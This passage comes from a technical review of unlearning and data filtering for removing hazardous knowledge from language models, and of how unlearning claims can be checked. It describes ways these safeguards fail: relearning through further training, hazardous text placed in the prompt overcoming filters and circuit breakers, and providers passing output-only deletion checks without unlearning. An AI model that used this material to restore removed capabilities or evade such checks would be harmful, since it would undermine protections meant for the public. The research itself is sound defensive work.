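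Since training a fresh copy is expensive, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. With $\theta_u$ for the unlearned weights and $N$ for random ones, the copy starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the copy is unchanged, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1 it starts from scratch. More damage makes the copy more resistant to relearning but takes more compute to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the compute used. For multiplication and division, it improved meaningfully only once $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, the copies resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining took. The unlearning step needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

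At intermediate settings, information about the old weights can pass through the bottleneck. Lee and colleagues made their main comparisons with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so each weight starts at 0.4 times its old value plus 0.06 times a random number. If the old and random values follow bell curves of the same width, each starting weight still carries $\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+(0.4/0.06)^2\big)$, or about 2.8 bits, of information about its old value. In their WMDP experiment on Gemma-2-2B, they set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. This map is injective, so it discards no information, and any loss must come from the distillation that follows.

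The WMDP copies relearned more slowly than the unlearned models but scored about 4.9% lower on MMLU. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, on 0.015% as much text as the original training run.

A fresh copy can still learn unwanted knowledge if the old model's outputs reveal it. If the blanking rule in the toy network missed one rewording of question 5, the copy could learn the code from that answer. If row 6 held "the answer to question 5, plus one", the copy would learn code 5 along with row 6. In the real experiments, poor unlearning made the copies less resistant to relearning. This happened with RMU, which had left the old model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

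The outputs can also carry a lot of hidden information. A list of probabilities for 32,000 possible tokens, at 16 bits each, takes 512,000 bits, while the single token a user sees carries at most 15. The relearning tests don't show how much knowledge of the forget set passed through those probabilities.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous text, but more than half of what it then flags is harmless. A developer has to choose between losing useful text and letting hazardous text through. The paper's method keeps all the text and reserves a small group of weights for the hazardous part.

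| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | used and updated | used but not updated |
| Labelled harmless | set to zero | used and updated |
| No confident label | used and updated | used and updated |

Training on harmless text thus teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

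In the largest test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general skill, the model with reserved weights was worse at biology than either filtered model. It needed about 5% more computation than an unfiltered model to reach the same general skill.

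Their explanation is that the reserved weights take up most of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text. Once these weights specialise in biology, a passage of biology in an article on another subject changes mainly those weights. The researchers measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the material to remove. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The percentage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

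Some knowledge may leak into the ordinary weights even when every label is right, because unlabelled text runs through both groups of weights and the updates to the ordinary ones depend partly on what the reserved ones contain. In a relearning test on the Wikipedia model, any such leak made little difference. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU.

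In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject its own module, so that a developer can switch on different combinations for different users. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module worked almost as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the labels were missing, it worked better than filtering, leaving the model as skilled on the removed subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. But their relearning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they warn that no method may be able to separate subjects that overlap heavily. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea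 to models with up to 32 billion weights by adding small modules to an already pretrained model.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move a finished model's hazardous knowledge into parts that can be removed. They work with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They add new experts, train the model to use them for hazardous text, delete them, and clean up what remains with RMU. This lowered the WMDP biology score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 80.8%.

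However, the new experts did not hold all the hazardous knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU lowered it further to 29.6%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score rose to 55.0%. Qwen3.5's score rose to only 42.8%, whereas the score of a version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

That comparison favors the method because the new experts could absorb much of what the model relearned. Jin and colleagues put them back before the further training and deleted them again afterwards. This protects a developer who wants to keep training a model before release. But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the extra experts, so the test doesn't measure how fast that person could recover the knowledge.

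### What developers say about their filters

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said that they filter harmful content out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists such missing details as an obstacle to comparing filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than most. It lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

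According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filter had reduced the model's abilities.

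*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model and training it to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the provider's software can insert but users can't. This may suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can insert the marker too.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filter keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can still supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well.

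Preserving the input matters when the prompt itself supplies the hazardous knowledge. The toy network with row 5 erased still carries question 5 through its layers, but the row it reaches is empty. If the prompt also contains the code, the layers carry that too, and a network that can copy text can output it. By the injectivity theorem, an ordinary language model almost surely preserves the whole prompt as well. Filtered models can use what the prompt contains because they learned to read by training on everything else.

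Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts. As with RMU, the information is probably still in the scrambled hidden states, and more training could make it usable again. None of O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt, even those that had both filtering and circuit breaking. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to be just as vulnerable to text in the prompt.

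How much an attacker gains is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for a hazardous paper can also read it without a model, but a capable model could still explain the paper or combine it with others. A company that runs its own models may even benefit from the weakness, since it could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

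### Facts the model can work out

A filter removes documents, but the documents that remain may contain or imply the same facts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that complete filtering leaves no information about the removed data, but this conclusion depends on their assumption that the removed and retained data are independent. Scientific papers aren't independent, because they cite, summarise and build on one another. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English web pages, but it picked up some French from phrases scattered through them.

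A capable model might also derive a missing fact by reasoning from harmless ones. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no sign of this, scoring at chance on the harder test. But these models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the standard biology questions right, so they were too weak to derive much by reasoning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

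Filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights in one study and 5 billion in another. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to the prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about what it was never taught, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only when a company runs the model itself, because nobody monitors downloaded copies.

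## How an unlearning claim can be checked

Whether a filtered model is the right reference for an unlearned one depends on what the developer claims. "This model has unlearned hazardous biology" may mean that certain documents no longer influence the model, that the model can't do what those documents taught, or that restoring the ability would take more than a stated amount of resources.

| Claim | Reference model | Access the checker needs |
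|---|---|---|
| The chosen data no longer influence the model | trained in the same way without those data | training records, and a way to confirm which procedure the developer ran |
| The capability is gone | trained without anything that teaches it | the weights, with permission to train them further |
| Restoring the capability costs more than a stated amount | none for the cost itself, but a never-taught model shows what ignorance would cost to repair | the weights, plus a stated attack, budget and passing score |

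Each claim can be true while another is false. A model retrained without 400 papers is free of their influence but may have learned the same facts from textbooks. A model can also lack a capability that takes little training to add. Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model, for example, learned its task in a single step.

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) splits the evaluation of an unlearning claim into six questions. One is whether the released model still treats a record differently from one it was not trained on. Another is whether comparing the model before and after unlearning reveals which records the developer deleted. The answers can differ, because general damage to the model may remove every sign of a record without any selective forgetting. They also depend on access, since an owner or regulator may hold both versions of a model and an ordinary user of an online service does not.

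*Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that every claim should name its reference model and explain how that model was trained, and that unlearning should preserve any capability the reference model has. That is right for a claim about data, but a claim that a capability is gone needs the stricter reference in the second row of the table.

### Weights don't reveal their history

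*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why examining a model's weights can't settle a claim about its data. Suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to the average of the data. Its owner trained it on 1 and 5, so the weight is 3. When someone asks the owner to delete the 5, the owner can point out that two other available records, 2 and 4, would also have given 3. If unlearning requires only that the weights could have arisen without the 5, the owner has met the requirement without changing the model.

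Each step of real training also uses an average, taken over the gradients of a batch of examples. Larger batches have more similar averages. Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, different datasets can lead to practically the same weights. They also tested single training steps on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000. When a step had used a certain image, they could find a batch without that image that gave nearly the same weights, with a difference of about one part in a million.

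An auditor could ask for a training log as well as the final weights. The log lists the batches and the intermediate weights, so the auditor can recompute each step to see whether the log is plausible. But different hardware rounds differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and an owner who holds the true log can change which examples it lists while keeping the discrepancies within that margin. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". An owner can prove, at most, that it ran a particular procedure.

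The experiment covers only individual steps in one small network, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to rewrite the log of a large language model. Exact replay, which reproduces a run bit for bit, would let the auditor reject any discrepancy. That should make substitution much harder, but it would not help with duplicates. If two people supplied the same record and one asks for deletion, the weights are the same whichever copy the owner used.

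Cryptographic methods can prove that a given computation used given data. Thudi and colleagues consider these methods the most promising, but warn that a model's owner could still use the earlier training run to choose the data, so an auditor would also have to know where the data came from. They expect such checks to cost too much for ordinary users, who would have to rely on a regulator.

This problem affects only claims about data. Two models with identical weights have identical capabilities, no matter how they were trained. The weights are therefore valid evidence about whether a capability is gone and how hard it would be to restore, which are the claims that matter most for hazardous knowledge.

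### Certified unlearning

Some procedures have been proved to meet the formal $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of unlearning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this certified removal and requires the guarantee to hold for every record in every dataset. The guarantee compares two random procedures, so it remains valid even though two training histories can produce the same weights.

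It also limits every possible test. Suppose a test tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Let $\alpha$ be the share of retrained models it wrongly labels as unlearned, and $\beta$ the share of unlearned models it misses. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives

$$\beta \ge \max\{0,\; 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha)\}.$$

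Suppose $\delta = 0$ and a test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test must miss at least 94.5% of unlearned models, so it does hardly better than flagging models at random. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula allows the test to miss as few as 0.6%, so a certificate with a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees almost nothing.

Most of the proofs also require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and neural network losses are not convex. Even where a proof applies, it covers only the procedure as written, and Thudi and colleagues point out that someone still has to verify that the developer ran it. The guarantee also covers only the specified records, so a certified model may still contain everything that can be learned from the remaining ones.

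*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests such guarantees by experiment. An auditor sets aside a pool of examples, adds a random half of them to the training data, trains a model and then unlearns that half. The auditor then uses the unlearned model's outputs to guess which examples from the pool it had been trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right half the time.

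Suppose there are only two possible forget sets and the auditor identifies the right one 90% of the time. Each unlearned model should be within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, so the two can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. This limits the auditor's accuracy to $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$, so 90% accuracy requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 1.1. An auditor who guesses about thousands of examples at once can establish a much larger minimum for $\varepsilon$, because so many correct guesses are very unlikely to be luck.

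For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the forget examples were drawn at random. The lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, and 81.5 for training on the retain set alone. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method with a certificate for convex losses, but the network's loss was not convex. Two methods whose proofs cover ordinary networks had bounds near zero. The result can depend on the data. On text from Shakespeare's plays, the bound for gradient ascent was only 0.17.

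These figures can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one. One of the methods with valid proofs scored about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its target $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, which is too large for the guarantee to mean anything in practice. The formal test also covers only $\delta = 0$, while the certificates allow a small $\delta$. The auditor also needs to run training and unlearning many times. The tests of uncertified methods used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and ten to evaluate them, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

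### Looking for signs of deletion

Three studies from November 2026 examine what someone can establish from a finished model without repeating its training. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, start from the problem that a provider who controls a model's outputs can pass output-only checks without unlearning anything. In their tests on image classifiers, such checks accepted about 97% of submissions that had left the hidden layers unchanged.

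One method compares the hidden states that each forgotten image produces in the original and unlearned models. It measures whether different units are active, how much the state's direction has changed, whether the state has new neighbours, and whether it is still typical of the image's class. Because any change to a model moves some hidden states, the method takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a difference between the two groups chance would produce. The method accepts a deletion if the actual difference exceeds that level on at least two of the four measures.

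The method judged 98.9% of real deletions correctly when the request covered a whole class and 94.9% when it covered individual images. Leaving out the comparison with retained images cut accuracy to 84.2% and 77.4%, respectively. But when the provider had deleted only three quarters of what the user requested, the method still accepted 84.2% of the class deletions and 64.7% of the individual-image deletions.

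The method also needs both models, and it assumes that the provider's software reports the true hidden states. More importantly for hazardous knowledge, it detects a targeted change in the hidden states, which doesn't show that the model has lost any knowledge. A model unlearned with RMU would probably pass such a comparison, even though further training brings most of the knowledge back. *Erased, but Not Gone* proposes a stricter test of whether the hidden states differ from a retrained network's systematically or only at random.

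Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to be able to show users that a deletion took place. They call this auditability and treat it as a fourth design goal, beside forgetting the requested data, keeping other abilities and not revealing to outsiders what the provider deleted. Their measure is the average drop in log-probability per token,

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \left[\log p_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_u(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

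where $p_0$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A deletion is auditable if $G$ is clearly larger for the requested data than for the retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested on TOFU met all four goals.

Such a gap is weak evidence of unlearning, as the remedy of Tiwary and colleagues shows. They train the model to make $G$ at least 6 on the forget set, so that each token becomes about 400 times less probable on average. The finished system drafts its answers with the original model, then rejects and redraws any draft for which $G$ is too large. This can keep forgotten answers from reaching users, but the system still uses the original weights, so it resembles the toy network with the blanking rule. A large $G$ is evidence that the provider suppressed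 certain answers, and only the provider can compute it.

Tests of unlearning can miss even a perfect deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on real photographs to test this, using retraining to ensure that the deletions were genuine. A standard test based on the models' outputs missed many of them. For 7.8% of the targets in one comparison, the test could detect the deletion only when it used more of the hidden state than the part that determines the output.

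A simpler experiment shows what goes wrong. A model learns to produce all 256 pairs of 16 colours and 16 shapes equally often. Luo and colleagues then retrain it without one pair, such as the red circle, and draw 1,020 samples. Counting how often each colour and each shape appears doesn't reliably identify the missing pair, because removing the red triangle instead would lower the count of reds by just as much. This approach failed for all 256 pairs, but counting pairs in the same samples succeeded every time, since a pair that the model still produces is absent from the samples by chance only about 2% of the time.

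They also prove a limit on scores that are weighted sums of a shared set of measurements. Suppose there are $n$ possible deletions, each with its own score, and that no score responds to any other deletion with more than a fraction $\rho$ of its response to its own. The number of independent measurements must then be at least

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}.$$

With 256 possible deletions and $\rho = 0.1$, this is 73. Separate counts of colours and shapes give only 30, so at least one score must respond to the wrong deletion at least 17% as strongly as to its own. In practice, the figure averaged 77.5%.

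Incomplete deletions are even harder to catch. If a request covers records 1 and 2 but a score reacts only to the loss of record 1, the score will be correct when the provider deleted both records or neither, but it will wrongly indicate a complete deletion when the provider deleted only record 1. A convincing test therefore has to include partial deletions among its controls.

### A worked comparison with a reference model

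The most informative check available on whether a model has unlearned a capability is to train it and a reference model further in exactly the same way. Suppose both models score 27% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. Suppose also that after a fixed amount of training on related material, the unlearned model scores 58% and the reference model 35%.

Training alone raised the reference model's score by 8 points, so it accounts for 8 of the 31 points the unlearned model gained. Those 8 points may come partly from new facts and partly from familiarity with the style of the questions, which is why critics object that relearning tests teach the answers. The remaining $58 - 35 = 23$ points are evidence of knowledge that survived the unlearning.

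The 23-point gap understates the difference in knowledge because of guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores $k + 0.25(1-k)$. A model that scores 58% then knows 44% of the answers, and one that scores 35% knows 13%, a difference of 31 percentage points. To judge how much of the removable knowledge survived, we also need the original model's score after the same training. If that score were 64%, the unlearned model would have kept $23/(64-35)$, or about 79%, of the original's advantage over the reference.

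A test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real difference from chance. The 95% margin of error on the 23-point difference is about 4 points with 1,000 questions and about 11 with 157, the size of the test group in Deeb and Roger's experiments. With only 20 questions it is about 30 points, so the whole difference could be chance. These margins don't include variation between training runs, which we can measure only by repeating the runs.

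*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for models that answer questions about images. The further training uses material related to the forgotten subject but never the test questions. The tester fixes the number of examples, the number of training steps, the learning rate and the weights that may change, and applies the same limits to a reference model trained only on the retain set. The tester then plots how much each model has recovered under each set of limits.

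The test should measure how much faster the unlearned model learns the material than a model that never knew it. If both were trained until they scored 90%, their final scores would not show that one had started with the knowledge. Speed alone can also mislead, as the one-weight model of Rosati and colleagues shows, which is one reason to keep the test questions out of the training. The two models should also be equally capable in general, or the better learner will gain more from the same material.

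A tester should first check whether the chosen score can detect the knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained one group of models with certain facts and another without them, then checked how well 13 measures distinguished the groups. They reported the probability that a model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical comparison with the reference model's answers reached 0.991, but classification accuracy reached only 0.604. That result concerns one benchmark, but it is a reason to test any multiple-choice measure this way before relying on it.

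Comparison with a reference model that never learned the facts can also reveal damage that looks like successful unlearning. When Chen and colleagues combined their attacks into a single robustness score, the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.881 and the reference scored 0.776. The reference had nothing for the attacks to recover, so the higher score probably means that gradient ascent left the model unable to answer. That model scored 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with 0.444 for the reference.

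The wording of test questions also matters, because a model can seem to have forgotten facts when the wording is familiar and still retain much of that knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes models that matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used during unlearning. On new phrasings, their loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which makes the answers roughly 17 times as probable. Only 3 of 820 candidate models passed all three of the study's criteria at fixed thresholds, though the paper attributes this more to the thresholds than to the unlearning methods.

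### When nobody has a reference model

When retraining isn't feasible, *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating which one was used. Several substitutes are possible, and each relies on an assumption.

A developer could train two small models, one with the hazardous text and one without, and use them to estimate how much the further training teaches a model that starts without the knowledge. This assumes the estimate holds for larger models. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could serve as a comparison for an unlearned model of similar size, but their training differed in other ways and they may learn at a different speed. An older model can also serve as the comparison if its training data predates the facts. Researchers can also train a model on invented facts and keep a copy without them, although facts taught by brief extra training may be easier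 to remove than the model's other knowledge.

If the substitutes disagree, the tester can report a range. If three of them had finished at 30%, 38% and 45% in the example above, the excess would be between 13 and 28 points, and all three would support the conclusion that some knowledge survived. If one had finished at 58%, the test would not have shown whether any knowledge survived.

Some evidence of failure needs no reference model, such as an answer that returns when someone rounds the weights, or a detailed explanation of a hazardous procedure that the prompt didn't supply. Probes take less effort and can also give a warning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often on models whose hidden states revealed more of the forgotten material. But a low score from any of these checks is hard to interpret without a reference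 model, because the model may lack the knowledge, the model may be damaged, or the test may be weak.

### What passing the tests establishes

Let $c$ be the smallest amount of training, in tokens, that could restore the capability by any method. An attack that succeeds with 10 million tokens shows that $c$ is at most 10 million. An attack that fails after 10 million tokens shows only that this attack needs more than that, and another attack may need less. Experiments can therefore lower our estimate of $c$ but can't establish a lower bound on it, which is what a developer asserts when claiming that restoration would take a lot of training.

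Testing a random sample of prompts helps only a little. If 300 prompts drawn at random from some source all fail to produce hazardous answers, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from that source would succeed, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. But an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and needs only one that works. The bound also doesn't cover other sources of prompts or attacks that change the weights.

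In 2024, RMU passed Li and colleagues' probing tests and then failed Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The probe results were correct, but probing is only one way to look for the knowledge.

Proving that knowledge is absent requires an argument that covers every possible test. A certificate provides such an argument for named records, and complete filtering does so if the remaining data reveal nothing about what the filter removed. Both depend on facts about the training process or the data that we can't confirm by testing the finished model.

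A developer can still make a narrower claim that others can check. For example, the developer could report that after each of five named attacks, using up to 300 million tokens each, the model scored no higher than a model that was never taught the subject and was given the same training. The developer should also report the number of test questions, the loss in general ability, and the date, because an attack published later may need less training.
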